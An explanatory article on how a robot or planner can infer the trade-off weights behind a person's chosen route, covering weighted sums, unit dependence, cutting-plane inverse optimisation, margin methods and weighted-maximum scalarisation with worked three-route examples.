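# Inferring the trade-offs behind a person's chosen path

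## What the robot has to do, and what a weight means

Choosing a route usually means giving up some of one thing to get more of another. A driver takes a longer road because it is faster, or a pedestrian takes a slower corridor because it is empty. Inferring the trade-off means working back from the chosen route to how much the person valued each thing. This problem comes up in robotics because a machine that plans routes with or for people needs some idea of what they care about.

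Korpan and Epstein (2018) suggested, near the end of *Toward Natural Explanations for a Robot's Navigation Plans*, that a robot could work out how a plan from a person, or from a planning program of unknown design, weighted its objectives. The robot could then report, for example, "You appear to consider distance twice as important as travel time." The paper is mainly about Why-Plan, a program that a robot uses to explain why its own planned path differs from the one a person would expect. Korpan and Epstein offered the reverse use as an extension and did not build it.

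The example sentence needs a meaning of "twice as important" that does not depend on the choice of units, but the most obvious meaning does.

### From weights to a path, and back

An objective is a quantity that a person may want to keep low or high, such as distance, travel time or crowding. Ordinary planning runs forwards, from objectives to a path. The planner stores the world as a graph whose nodes are places. Each edge joins two places that the robot can move directly between, and has a cost. Korpan and Epstein's robot searches this graph with A*, a standard algorithm that repeatedly extends the partial path with the lowest sum of cost so far and estimated remaining cost. If the estimate is never too high, the first complete path that A* selects has the lowest possible cost.

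The same algorithm returns different paths when the edge costs change. In Korpan and Epstein's illustration, edge costs that measure only length lead the robot straight through a crowd, and edge costs that also include crowding lead it the longer way round. (They call the edge costs "weights", as is common. The weights in their example sentence are something else: numbers that multiply a whole objective, such as distance, everywhere on the map.)

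The backward problem is to infer the weights from the path. A robot that knows the weights can plan for the same person on another day, between places for which that person has never shown it a route. It can also use them to investigate why the person chose a different path than it would have. The person may have different priorities, or different beliefs about the building, such as thinking a corridor is clear when it is packed. Why-Plan assumes that the robot and the person know the same facts about distances and crowds. Korpan and Epstein acknowledge that a person's question could arise because this assumption is wrong, and say that a broader system would look for the cause of the mismatch. If some set of weights reproduces the person's path on the robot's own map, different priorities are enough to explain the disagreement. If no set does, different beliefs become a more plausible explanation.

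People also have trouble working out the trade-offs behind a robot's choices. *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning*, a paper on software that plans with several objectives, starts from the observation that users may not know whether the software is making the right decisions, because they cannot see why it accepted one trade-off over another.

### Three routes and one exchange rate

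Suppose a person can choose between three routes to a destination. Route A goes through the town centre, is 6 km long and takes 24 minutes. Route B follows a main road, is 8 km long and takes 16 minutes. Route C follows a motorway, is 12 km long and takes 12 minutes. The person chooses B.

Each of these routes is Pareto-optimal, meaning no other available route is better on one objective without being worse on another. A is the shortest, C is the fastest, and B is shorter than C and faster than A. A route of 9 km and 20 minutes would not be Pareto-optimal, because B is both shorter and faster. Someone who cares only about distance and time has no reason to take such a route, and an observer can't learn from it how they trade the two off.

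The usual way to choose among Pareto-optimal routes is a weighted sum. The planner multiplies each objective by a weight and adds the results:

cost = (distance weight × distance) + (time weight × time)

The planner chooses the route with the lowest weighted sum. If all the weights are positive, that route is always Pareto-optimal, because any route that was at least as good on every criterion and better on one would have a lower sum. Planners use this to generate sensible candidates. Shaikh and Goodrich (2020), in *A Measure to Match Robot Plans to Human Intent*, studied a ground robot that had to balance speed, stealth and safety on a map with obstacles and enemy sensors. They ran a planner with different weights to get nine paths for each map, all Pareto-optimal.

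Only the ratio of the two weights affects the choice. Doubling both weights doubles every cost and leaves the order of the routes alone. So one can divide through by the time weight and write the cost in minutes as

cost = t + λd

where t is the time in minutes, d is the distance in kilometres and λ (lambda) is the distance weight divided by the time weight. λ has units of its own, minutes per kilometre, and these give it a plain reading as an exchange rate: λ is the number of extra minutes the person would accept to save one kilometre. The costs of the three routes at a few values of λ are as follows.

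| Route | Distance | Time | Cost at λ = 0.5 | Cost at λ = 2 | Cost at λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 km | 24 min | 27 min | 36 min | 84 min |
| B | 8 km | 16 min | 20 min | **32 min** | 96 min |
| C | 12 km | 12 min | **18 min** | 36 min | 132 min |

A person who would give up only half a minute to save a kilometre should take the motorway. At two minutes per kilometre the best route is B, and at ten (λ = 10) it is A, the slow route through town, with a total of 84 minutes. The minutes in the cost columns include inconvenience as well as travel time. B takes 16 minutes, and its 8 km count as a further 16 minutes of inconvenience to a person with λ = 2.

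The table shows which route follows from a given λ, but the choice of B does not by itself show that λ is 2. At λ = 3, for example, the costs are 42, 40 and 48 minutes, so B still has the lowest cost.

Route planners already use a number of this kind. GraphHopper, a company that sells routing software, documents a setting called distance_influence, which is the number of seconds an extra kilometre must save for the planner to accept it. In the company's example, the setting is 100 and a reference route is 10 km long and takes 600 seconds, so an 11 km alternative is acceptable only if it takes no more than 500 seconds. A person with λ = 2 would need a setting of 120. The two extra kilometres of B would then have to save 240 seconds compared with A, and they save 480. The four extra kilometres of C would have to save 480 seconds compared with B, but they save only 240. The planner therefore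 chooses B, the same route that the weighted sum gives. The documentation warns that the arithmetic gets more complicated when a user also assigns priorities to particular kinds of road, since these change a road's score without changing its travel time.

### Why "twice as important" needs a scale

At λ = 2 the distance weight is 2 and the time weight is 1, but this ratio depends on measuring distance in kilometres and time in minutes. It therefore doesn't show that "distance is twice as important as travel time", which is the example Korpan and Epstein give.

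Suppose the robot stores distances in metres and times in seconds, as many robots do. Two minutes per kilometre is 120 seconds per 1,000 metres, or 0.12 seconds per metre. The person and the routes are the same as before. Each route's weighted total is 60 times larger (2,160 seconds for A, 1,920 for B and 2,160 for C), so B's is still the lowest by the same proportion. But the ratio of distance weight to time weight is now 0.12 to 1. If the robot treated this ratio as a measure of importance, it would report that travel time matters about eight times as much to the person as distance.

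Some designers avoid units by dividing each objective by its spread, the difference between its largest and smallest values over the available routes. Distances here run from 6 to 12 km, a spread of 6 km, and times from 12 to 24 minutes, a spread of 12 minutes. One unit of rescaled distance is then 6 km, which is worth 12 minutes at λ = 2. One unit of rescaled time is also 12 minutes, so the ratio is 1 to 1, and the robot would now report that the two objectives are equally important.

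The problem is just as bad when somebody tries to act on the sentence. If a robot takes "distance is twice as important as travel time" to mean a weight ratio of 2 to 1, the route it plans depends on how distance and travel time are scaled.

| Scale | Ratio when λ = 2 min/km | λ implied by a ratio of 2 to 1 | Cheapest route at that λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kilometres and minutes | 2 to 1 | 2 min/km | B |
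| Metres and seconds | 0.12 to 1 | about 33 min/km | A |
| Each objective divided by its spread | 1 to 1 | 4 min/km | A and B tie |

The figure of 33 minutes per kilometre comes from reading the ratio as two seconds per metre. Hardly anybody would sit in traffic for an extra half hour to shorten a drive by one kilometre, but a robot that used metres and seconds by default would infer that its user had that preference.

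A bare ratio is clear when both quantities are already in the same unit. *OpenTripPlanner's Route Request*, the settings reference for an open-source journey planner, lists a setting called bikeReluctance with a default of 2.0. It weighs time spent cycling against time spent on public transport, so a minute on a bicycle counts as much as two minutes on a bus. Switching to seconds or hours rescales both times equally, so the 2.0 doesn't change. Distance and travel time have no common unit, so saying that one matters "twice" as much as the other has no clear meaning until someone supplies one.

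The difficulty is old outside robotics. In *The weighted sum method for multi-objective optimization*, Marler and Arora (2010) studied what the weights mean in engineering design, where a designer often picks them before seeing any solutions. They related the weights to the designer's preferences and to the objectives' values. They concluded that the method has fundamental deficiencies as a way of stating preferences in advance, and they wrote guidelines to help designers avoid using it blindly.

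### Normalising the objectives

Rescaling is still useful because raw numbers can differ enormously in size. In one of Korpan and Epstein's simulated examples, the robot's path and the person's path differed by 9.6 in length and by 6,729 in crowding score. If a planner added those two numbers, length would barely affect the total. Normalisation, which puts every objective on the same fixed range, prevents this and also handles objectives that have no natural unit.

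*Plan Explanations that Exploit a Cognitive Spatial Model* (Korpan and Epstein, 2021) scales scores to between 0 and 10. Shaikh and Goodrich's scores run from 0 to 1, with 1 for the best candidate path on that objective and 0 for the worst. The choice of 10 or 1 as the maximum multiplies both objectives alike and cancels in the ratio, but it does matter which real distances and times are assigned to the two ends of the scale.

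When the ends of each scale come from the candidates themselves, a weight measures how much the gap between the best candidate and the worst matters. Decision analysts build this into their interviews. UK government guidance, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, describes swing weighting, a procedure that considers both the size of that gap on each criterion and the criterion's relative importance. For the three routes, an analyst would ask the person to compare two improvements: cutting the distance from 12 km to 6, and cutting the time from 24 minutes to 12. A person with λ = 2 values them equally, so the 1 to 1 ratio is correct for these two improvements, but it does not carry over to others.

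It fails to carry over in ways that a robot would soon encounter. Suppose the map software lists a fourth route of 18 km and 24 minutes, which nobody would take because it is longer and slower than both B and C. The spread in distance grows from 6 km to 12 km, the spread in time stays at 12 minutes, and the normalised ratio at λ = 2 rises from 1:1 to 2:1. The robot would report that distance had become twice as important to the person, when only the list of routes had changed.

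Normalised weights also go wrong when they are saved for later use. Suppose the robot records that distance and time are equally important on the normalised scale, and the next day the person has only two routes, one of 5 km and 15 minutes and the other of 7 km and 12 minutes. With two Pareto-optimal routes, each is the best on one objective and the worst on the other, so equal weights always give a tie, even if the longer road is only 100 metres longer and ten minutes faster. With λ = 2 the costs are 25 and 26 minutes, so the person should slightly prefer the shorter road, and in the 100-metre case should strongly prefer the faster one. Storing the spreads with the normalised weights fixes the problem, but together they contain exactly the same information as λ in a less readable form.

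The word "importance" can also mislead in Shaikh and Goodrich's system, where the numbers are targets rather than multipliers. A person's intent is a list of importances between 0 and 1, one for each objective, and the system treats each as a target that the path's normalised score should reach. The more the system has to relax a target for a path to meet it, the lower that path ranks. In the three-route example, if scores between best and worst fall on a straight line, B scores about 0.67 on both distance and time. B misses the distance target when the importances are 0.8 for distance and 0.4 for time, but meets both targets when they are 0.4 and 0.2, even though distance is "twice as important" in each case.

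Shaikh and Goodrich checked their ranking against people's judgments. They showed online participants four paths on each of nine maps, gave an instruction such as "go quickly", and asked which paths fitted it best. The average rankings across 47 participants closely matched the computed ones (a correlation of 0.91), though individual rankings matched less well (a mean rank correlation of about 0.71). This is decent evidence that people and the metric order paths similarly under simple instructions. The study did not test "twice as important", because the instructions named one or two objectives and no ratio, and Shaikh and Goodrich chose the numerical importances by hand. They list how a person could express an intent in numbers as an open question.

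### Stating the rate in units

It is safer to keep the exchange rate and state its units. "About two extra minutes to save a kilometre" means the same thing whether the robot computes in metres or miles, and adding a bad route to the list doesn't change it. The person can also check it against their own experience, which is hard to do with a ratio of importances. This exchange rate corresponds to what decision analysts call a value trade-off. In *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs*, Keeney (2002) defines this as how much one must gain on one objective to make up for achieving less on another, and describes twelve mistakes that people frequently make in determining one.

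Transport economists call the same kind of quantity the value of travel time. The two objectives are money and time, and the exchange rate is the amount a traveller would pay to save an hour. Someone planning a bridge can use a figure in pounds per hour, but could not use a statement like "time is three times as important as money".

An exchange rate is still a simplification, because in the formula t + λd the sixth kilometre saved is worth as many minutes as the first, and a real driver may not see it that way. It also requires measurable objectives. Distance and time are easy to measure, but for crowding, the designer has to pick a unit, perhaps the number of people the robot passes within a metre, before the robot can estimate how many minutes a person would spend to avoid one of them.

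## Finding the weights that make the chosen path the best one

The person in the example took route B, the main road. We assume for now that they chose perfectly, meaning that they knew the distance and time of every route and took the one with the lowest t + λd for their own value of λ. The total for B was then no higher than the total for A or C, and each comparison puts a limit on λ.

Against A, the slow route through town, the comparison is

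16 + 8λ ≤ 24 + 6λ

which simplifies to λ ≤ 4. B is 2 km longer than A and 8 minutes faster, so anyone willing to spend more than four minutes to save a kilometre would have taken A. Against C, the motorway, the comparison is

16 + 8λ ≤ 12 + 12λ

which simplifies to λ ≥ 1. C is 4 km longer than B and 4 minutes faster, so anyone unwilling to spend even one minute to save a kilometre would have taken C.

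The choice of B therefore puts λ between 1 and 4 minutes per kilometre, and every value inside that range fits the choice equally well. If distance is divided by its spread of 6 km and travel time by its spread of 12 minutes, distance is λ/2 times as important as travel time. Travel time is then twice as important as distance at λ = 1, while distance is twice as important as travel time at λ = 4. Even after the robot has chosen a scale, the same drive fits both the sentence that Korpan and Epstein imagined and its opposite.

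The other two routes would have led to different ranges:

| Route chosen | Limit from each rejected route | Consistent values of λ |
|---|---|---|
| A | λ ≥ 4 (from B), λ ≥ 2 (from C) | 4 or more |
| B | λ ≤ 4 (from A), λ ≥ 1 (from C) | 1 to 4 |
| C | λ ≤ 2 (from A), λ ≤ 1 (from B) | 0 to 1 |

Someone who takes A could have a λ of 5 or 500, because no shorter route was available to test how much more they would give up for a shorter drive. The range for C starts at zero only because the robot assumes nobody prefers a longer drive for its own sake.

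### More objectives and more routes

Adding an objective can greatly widen the range of λ. Suppose A has ten traffic lights, B has four and C has none, and let μ be the number of extra minutes the person would accept to avoid one light. The two inequalities become λ ≤ 4 + 3μ and λ ≥ 1 + μ. If the person doesn't mind lights (μ = 0), the range is still 1 to 4. If they would accept one extra minute to avoid a light (μ = 1), it is 2 to 7. If μ is unknown, λ has no upper limit. For example, a person with λ = 20 and μ = 10 would also take B, which would count as 216 minutes, against 244 for A and 252 for C.

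The general rule has the same form for any number of objectives. Let f(p) be the list of totals for path p, such as its distance, time and number of lights, and let w be the list of weights. The observed path p* is the best one if

w · f(p*) ≤ w · f(p) for every other path p

where the dot stands for the weighted sum. Doubling a set of weights that satisfies all these inequalities gives another set that does, and so does adding two such sets together. The consistent weights therefore form a cone, a region that starts at zero and spreads outwards in straight lines. With distance and time alone, the cone for B is a wedge. Along one edge the distance weight equals the time weight (in kilometres and minutes), and along the other it is four times as large.

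Three routes are easy to compare by hand, but a street grid of ten blocks by ten has 184,756 routes from one corner to the opposite one that never head away from the destination. Writing an inequality for each would be wasteful because most don't affect the answer, just as the inequality between the prices of A and C made no difference to anyone who chose B.

### Using the planner to find the inequalities

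The robot can find the inequalities that matter by using its planner to look for a route that would have beaten the person's:

1. Guess a set of weights.
2. Run the planner with those weights.
3. If the planner's route costs no less than the person's route, stop. The weights are consistent.
4. Otherwise, add the inequality that says the person's route must cost no more than the planner's route.
5. Choose new weights that satisfy every inequality collected so far, and return to step 2.

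This is called a cutting-plane method because each new inequality cuts away a region of possible weights that includes the latest guess. Step 5 allows more than one choice of weights. In the two runs below, the robot moves to the nearest value of λ that satisfies the inequalities.

| Guess | Cost of A | Cost of B | Cost of C | Planner's route | Inequality added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 5 | 54 | 56 | 72 | A | λ ≤ 4 |
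| λ = 4 | 48 | 48 | 60 | A or B | none, stop |
| | | | | | |
| λ = 0 | 24 | 16 | 12 | C | λ ≥ 1 |
| λ = 1 | 30 | 24 | 24 | B or C | none, stop |

Both runs end with a consistent λ after a single inequality, but at opposite ends of the range. The run from 5 never compares B with C closely enough to discover the lower limit, and the run from 0 never discovers the upper one. A robot that reported only the final number, on the normalised scale, would tell the person that distance mattered twice as much after one run and that time did after the other. To get the whole range, it can run the procedure twice, choosing the largest λ that the inequalities allow each time it reaches step 5 and then, in the second run, the smallest. (It needs some ceiling for the first guess, such as 60 minutes per kilometre.)

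The procedure always finishes on a map with finitely many routes. Each round finds a route that beats the person's under the current weights, and this route must be new because those weights already satisfy the inequalities for all the routes found earlier. In practice, the number of rounds is usually far smaller than the number of routes. Burton and Toint (1992), in *On an instance of the inverse shortest paths problem*, used a method of this kind to find a weight for each road that would give the observed routes the lowest total weight. Their largest city test had 822 junctions, 1,447 road links and 6,806 routes to fit at once. It took 468 rounds, and 229 of the added inequalities held as exact ties at the end. Running the planner took much of the computing time.

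Harder planning problems can make the procedure slow. *Inverse Mixed Integer Optimization* (2025) covers problems in which some decisions must be whole numbers, and traces the first cutting-plane method for them to Wang (2009). That method can converge slowly because each round rules out only one or a few solutions. Bodur and colleagues later limited the search for rival solutions to a smaller region, and also tried stopping it early. In their comparison, versions with early stopping solved more problems within an hour. Early stopping makes sense for routes too, because any route that scores better than the person's under the current weights gives a valid inequality, even if it isn't the best one.

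### Staying close to a prior guess

A robot that needs a single λ, for instance to plan tomorrow's route, needs a further rule for choosing one from the range. Burton and Toint choose the values closest to an earlier estimate. Their main application was traffic modelling, where planners have an estimate of what each road costs a driver, but drivers' own sense of cost often differs. When drivers take a route that the model doesn't predict, the planners want to change the estimates only as much as necessary. Burton and Toint therefore minimise the sum of the squared changes, subject to the route inequalities and to no road having a negative cost. If any set of costs meets these constraints, exactly one minimises the sum.

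One of their examples is a network of eight junctions and thirteen roads. Under the prior estimates, an observed route has a total weight of 31, while the lowest-weight route between the same two points has a total of 13. Both routes start with the same road, and the remaining three roads total 30 on the observed route and 12 on the other. For that observation alone, the smallest correction subtracts 3 from the weight of each of those three roads on the observed route and adds 3 to each of the three on the other, so that both stretches total 21.

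The tie is typical, because the method changes an estimate only when the observed route contradicts it, and then only until the observed route ties with its best rival. In the three-route example, a prior guess of λ = 2 would stay at 2, while a guess of 5 would become 4 and a guess of 0 would become 1, as in the two runs above. The quality of the answer therefore depends heavily on the guess. It would be reasonable to start with a λ estimated from many other drivers, but not with a programmer's default.

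Zimmermann and Frejinger (2020) point out in *A tutorial on recursive models for analyzing and predicting path choice behavior* that Burton and Toint's method looks for a separate cost for each road and doesn't assume that the cost comes from the road's features. Such costs can reproduce routes on the same network, but they don't apply to a new town, and they don't give the robot a trade-off between distance and time to report.

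Researchers still study variants of the problem, often with a different measure of closeness. Zimmermann and Frejinger describe 1995 work by Zhang and colleagues that adds up the absolute changes instead of their squares, which turns the problem into a linear programme (maximising or minimising a weighted sum subject to linear inequalities). *The Restricted Inverse Optimal Value Problem on Shortest Path under $l_\infty$ Norm* (2026) measures closeness by the largest single change, in networks without loops.

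### Ruling out zero weights

Without a prior guess, the robot can always explain the choice of B by setting both weights to zero. Every route then has a cost of zero, so B ties with every other route for the lowest cost. Writing the cost as t + λd avoids this by fixing the time weight at 1, but it also excludes anyone who doesn't care about time at all, and that indifference could explain choosing A.

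Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, met this difficulty in a broader setting. Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a reward function from observed sequences of decisions, where a reward is just a cost with the sign reversed. In their setting an action can have several possible outcomes, and the robot observes a policy, a rule that gives the action for every state. For a policy that always takes action a₁ (the labels can differ from state to state), they proved that the policy is optimal exactly when, for every other action a,

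$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \ge 0$$

Here R lists the reward in each state, P holds the probabilities of moving between states under an action, I is the identity matrix, and γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. The term (I − γP)⁻¹R is the total discounted reward from following the observed policy. So the condition holds when taking a different action once and then returning to the policy would never increase this total. This needs one inequality for each state and alternative action, far fewer than one for each alternative policy. But R = 0 satisfies all of them, and so do many other rewards.

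Ng and Russell's remedy is to choose a reward that separates the observed policy from its rivals as much as possible. IISc's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a university lecture, writes out a version of this as a linear programme, and it carries over easily to the three routes. Let u be the distance weight, v the time weight and m the margin by which B beats its closest rival. The robot then maximises m subject to

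m ≤ 8v − 2u (B beats A by at least m)

m ≤ 4u − 4v (B beats C by at least m)

with u and v both between 0 and 1. The solution is u = 1 and v = 0.5, with a margin of 2. The ratio of the weights gives λ = 2, the value at which A and C cost the same and B is equally far ahead of both. The upper bound on the weights is essential, because otherwise the robot could double the margin forever by doubling the weights.

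Ng and Russell also subtract a penalty for large rewards. According to The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, the aim is a simpler reward function that is zero in all but a few states. But the penalty can be too large. If the robot subtracts a multiple of u + v from m in the three-route example, small multiples don't change the answer, but with any multiple above 4/3 the penalty exceeds the margin and the best weights are zero again.

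In the more realistic case where the robot sees some journeys instead of a whole policy, Ng and Russell's algorithm resembles the cutting-plane procedure. It finds the reward that best separates the observed behaviour from the rival policies collected so far, works out the best policy for that reward, adds it to the rivals and repeats.

Ng and Russell rightly call their selection rules heuristics. A person with λ = 1.2 and a person with λ = 2 would both choose B. The first would prefer B by a smaller margin, but the robot can't observe that margin.

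### Larger margins over less similar routes

Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006) extended the idea of a margin in *Maximum Margin Planning*. They wanted outdoor robots to learn from paths a person had drawn on a map how strongly to avoid different kinds of terrain. Their method requires the example path to beat every other path, and by a larger margin when the other path is more different. A simple measure of difference is the number of places that the other path visits and the example doesn't. Among the weights that meet this requirement, the method chooses the ones with the smallest sum of squares. Zero weights fail because they give no margin. The method also allows violations but penalizes them, so it can still choose weights when none fit perfectly.

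Suppose the three routes share no road, and the robot measures difference by the length of the rival route. B must then beat A by 6 and C by 12:

8v − 2u ≥ 6

4u − 4v ≥ 12

The smallest weights that satisfy both are u = 5 and v = 2, so λ = 2.5. If the robot required the same margin over both routes, it would get λ = 2 as before. The person's choice is the same in both cases, and the extra half minute per kilometre comes from how the designer defined difference.

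Solving this directly is slow on a large map, so Ratliff and colleagues run the planner in a loop. Each round temporarily reduces the penalty for places off the example path, to favor other paths, and then runs A*. The program raises the weight of each feature that A*'s path has more of than the example, lowers the weight of each feature it has less of, shrinks all the weights slightly, and repeats.

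In one experiment the robot learned from satellite images. After a single example of a path that kept to the road, it followed roads in a different part of the map, and after one that stayed among trees, it kept under cover there. Another experiment used laser measurements taken from a helicopter to compare maximum margin planning with a classifier trained to predict the next step from nearby features. The classifier typically got 70 to 85 per cent of individual steps right, but its complete paths matched the examples poorly. Maximum margin planning did much better on paths it hadn't trained on.

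These results are good for imitation, which is the method's purpose. Ratliff and colleagues say they aim to reproduce the demonstrated behaviour and do not assume that the demonstrator has a reward function of this form. A robot that only has to choose similar routes can use 2.5 with little risk. But if it tells the person "you would spend two and a half minutes to save a kilometre", it claims more precision than one drive along B can support.

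### Changing the map instead of the weights

Inverse optimisation can also be used to explain to a person why a robot takes a particular route. In *Explaining Path Plan Optimality*, Brandão, Coles and Magazzeni (2021) consider a user who expected path B and asks why path A is optimal instead. Their program explains this by finding the smallest change to the map that would make B optimal.

The three routes show how this differs from changing the weights. A robot with λ = 5 takes A because its weighted total is 54 minutes, against 56 for B. The two would tie if λ fell to 4, or if λ stayed at 5 and A took 26 minutes instead of 24. So when the person takes B, it may be because they care less about distance than the robot does, or because they have heard about roadworks in the town centre.

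Brandão and colleagues change only the map, a navigation mesh that divides the walkable ground into polygons, each labelled with a terrain type. In most of their examples, easy ground had a weight of 1 per metre and hard ground, such as stairs, had a weight of 8. An explanation is a list of polygons whose labels would have to change. In one case, the user expected a short route over two staircases, and the explanation was that 14 polygons on those staircases would have to be easy ground for that route to be the best.

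The researchers tested two ways of finding the changes on a university campus map with 4,935 nodes. One put the whole map into a single optimisation problem and took about 60 to 85 seconds. The other used the cutting-plane approach, adding one rival route at a time, and took 0.4 to 1.6 seconds. Both found explanations of the same length. An older method that searched through possible changes to the map was slightly faster when only two or four polygons had to change, but it took 49 minutes for the 14-polygon case and more than an hour for cases with more changes.

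Several different changes often tied for the smallest. In one example, changing any of 22 different sets of 37 polygons would have made the user's route the best. The program can list every set, but seeing the full list didn't help people much. In a study, 19 people who had experience with planning software guessed which of two paths was faster and then saw an explanation, over several problems on the same map. Median accuracy was 80 per cent for those who saw one explanation per problem and about 65 per cent for those who saw all of them. The second group did no better than people who saw only the difference in cost. Brandão and colleagues suggest that lists of up to 27 explanations overwhelmed people. Only 12 or 13 people saw each kind of explanation, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

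## What to do when no weights make the path the best one

Suppose the map also has a route D, which follows a ring road, is 11 km long and takes 14 minutes, and the person takes that one. No other route beats D on both counts, because A and B are slower and C is longer. The comparisons that set limits on λ now give

14 + 11λ ≤ 16 + 8λ, so λ ≤ 2/3 (D costs no more than B)

14 + 11λ ≤ 12 + 12λ, so λ ≥ 2 (D costs no more than C)

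No λ satisfies both, so a weighted sum never selects D, even though D is Pareto-optimal.

The choice can still be reasonable. The person chose a route three kilometres longer than B to save two minutes, which suggests that distance hardly matters to them. But that route also takes two minutes longer than C and saves only one kilometre, which suggests that distance matters a good deal. Both trade-offs make sense if the person minds an extra kilometre more when the drive is already long. A weighted sum can't represent that preference because it applies the same λ to every kilometre.

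Route G, which is 9 km long and takes 18 minutes, is worse than B at every λ because B is both shorter and faster. If the person takes G, they either care about something besides distance and time or did not pick the best route.

### Why a weighted sum misses D

If we plot the routes with distance along the bottom and time up the side, better routes are nearer the bottom left corner. Routes with the same total t + λd lie on a straight line that slopes downwards, more steeply when λ is larger. As this line slides out from the corner, the first route it touches has the lowest total. A steep line touches A first, a shallow one touches C, and those in between touch B.

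The line joining B and C falls by one minute per kilometre and reaches 13 minutes at 11 km. D, also at 11 km, is at 14 minutes, one minute above that line. A line moving out from the corner therefore reaches B or C before D, whatever its slope.

Optimisation researchers call a solution like D unsupported. *Grouping Strategies on Two-Phase Methods for Bi-objective Combinatorial Optimization* (2025) defines an unsupported solution as one that is Pareto-optimal but not optimal for any set of weights. When the decisions are whole numbers, most of the Pareto-optimal solutions may be unsupported, according to *A simple and efficient dichotomic search algorithm* (2019).

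### Measuring the misfit

The robot can still look for the λ that comes closest to explaining the route. For each λ, it calculates the difference between the cost of the person's route and the lowest cost of any route, and it keeps the λ with the smallest difference.

| λ | Cheapest route | Excess cost of D | Excess cost of G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | C | 2 min | 6 min |
| 0.5 | C | 1.5 min | 4.5 min |
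| 1 | B or C | **1 min** | **3 min** |
| 2 | B | 4 min | 4 min |
| 4 | A or B | 10 min | 6 min |

The smallest excess is 1 minute for D and 3 minutes for G, both at λ = 1. D and G lie behind the line from B to C by these same amounts.

On a large map, the cutting-plane procedure needs only a small change to find this number. *Scalable Unsupervised Multi-Criteria Trajectory Segmentation and Driving Preference Mining* (Barth, Jepsen and colleagues, 2020) lets the weighted total of the person's route exceed each rival's by up to δ, then minimises δ. The paper applies this to 1,306,392 vehicle journeys in Denmark, with travel time, congestion, crowdedness and number of intersections as the objectives. Only 590,251 of the journeys, about 45 per cent, were optimal for at least one set of weights.

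Many of the journeys that don't fit exactly aren't close to fitting. Under the best-fitting weights, the planner's route cost 87 per cent as much as the driver's, on average across all journeys. The figure is 100 per cent for journeys that fit exactly, so it must average about 76 per cent for the rest. For D, it is 96 per cent.

A small excess like D's could come from a slip in the person's judgement, or from a map that overstates D's travel time by a minute. A large excess is more likely to come from a stop on the way or an objective missing from the model. But the size of the excess doesn't identify the cause. A route of 8.1 km and 16.1 minutes has an excess of only 0.2 minutes, yet, like G, it is worse than B on both objectives. The robot should therefore check separately whether another route is better than the person's on every objective. Even an excess of zero doesn't prove that the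 person adds up weighted objectives, since people who follow other rules can also choose B.

The excess also depends on how the robot scales the weights. The table fixes the time weight at 1, whereas Barth and colleagues make the weights add up to 1. If the robot does the same, measuring in kilometres and minutes, the best λ is still 1 for D but changes to 4 for G. *Inverse Optimization* (2021), a survey of the field, also describes a relative version, which divides the cost of the observed choice by the cost of the best one and so doesn't depend on the scaling. By that measure, D costs at least 4 per cent more than the best route. G costs at least 12.5 per cent more, and this minimum holds at every λ from 1 to 4, so the robot has no reason to prefer one value in that range.

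### Cutting the journey into pieces

If the driver made a stop, the robot can treat the journey as several shorter ones. Barth and colleagues' program starts at the beginning of a route, finds the longest stretch from there that is optimal for some set of weights, cuts the route where that stretch ends, and repeats from the cut. The researchers tested it on journeys containing known breaks of 3 to 33 minutes. About 58 per cent of the breaks fell exactly on a cut, and over 80 per cent were within two road segments of one. One cut marked a detour to a petrol station that the data had not recorded as a stop.

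The program also made more than two cuts for every known break, and the researchers could not tell how many of the extra cuts marked real events. The weights can differ from piece to piece, and then the robot has no one trade-off to report. Oehrlein, Förster and colleagues (2018), in *Inferring Routing Preferences of Bicyclists from Sparse Sets of Trajectories*, avoid this by looking for one trade-off that explains a cyclist's route in as few pieces as possible.

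A program that can cut a route into any number of pieces can usually make it fit, because a single stretch of road is nearly always the best way between its two ends. Researchers should therefore report the number of cuts along with the weights.

### Counting only the worse objective

The person may judge each route only by its largest weighted objective (a weighted maximum) instead of adding the objectives. For example, they may choose the route that minimizes the larger of 1.2 times the distance in kilometres and the time in minutes.

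| Route | 1.2 × km | Minutes | Cost (the larger) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7.2 | 24 | 24 |
| B | 9.6 | 16 | 16 |
| C | 14.4 | 12 | 14.4 |
| D | 13.2 | 14 | **14** |
| G | 10.8 | 18 | 18 |

D now has the lowest cost, as it does for any multiplier between about 1.17 and 1.45. G still can't have the lowest cost with any multiplier, because B is lower than G in both columns.

Wilde, Smith and Alonso-Mora (2024) use this rule for robots in *Scalarizing Multi-Objective Robot Planning Problems Using Weighted Maximization*. They draw on an established result in optimisation that for every Pareto-optimal path, some set of weights makes it the best under a weighted maximum. They also add a tiny sum of the objectives to break ties, so that the planner doesn't return a path that is needlessly bad on an objective that isn't the largest. In one of their examples, a robot passes two obstacles, and the objectives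 are path length and closeness to an obstacle. The robot can go between the obstacles or around them, and this choice puts dents in the set of Pareto-optimal trade-offs, like the one that contains D. The weighted sum found many paths between the obstacles but few around them, and finer tuning of the weights would not have helped.

To compare the two rules, Wilde and colleagues drew 200 random sets of weights and counted the clearly different paths each rule produced. In the obstacle problem, the weighted sum produced 9 and the weighted maximum 17. The gap was smaller for a car on a three-lane road (22 against 29) and much larger for one of two problems on a graph of 1,000 points (11 against 40). The experiments did not test whether people choose by either rule, and the researchers left learning a user's preferences with the weighted maximum to future work.

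Oehrlein and colleagues describe an earlier method for two objectives, from Balteanu and colleagues in 2013. It takes a single path and finds the weighting whose best path, under a weighted maximum, is most similar to it. Oehrlein and colleagues object that standard routing algorithms can't use the result to plan new routes.

These algorithms are fast because they keep only the way of reaching each junction that has the lowest score. This is safe when the score is a sum, but it can discard the best path when the score is a maximum. Suppose one way to a junction is 5 km and takes 4 minutes, and another is 3 km and takes 7 minutes. With the multiplier of 1.2 on distance, they score 6 and 7, so an ordinary planner would discard the second. But if the rest of the journey is 5 km and takes 3 minutes, the whole path scores 12 using the first way and 10 using the second.

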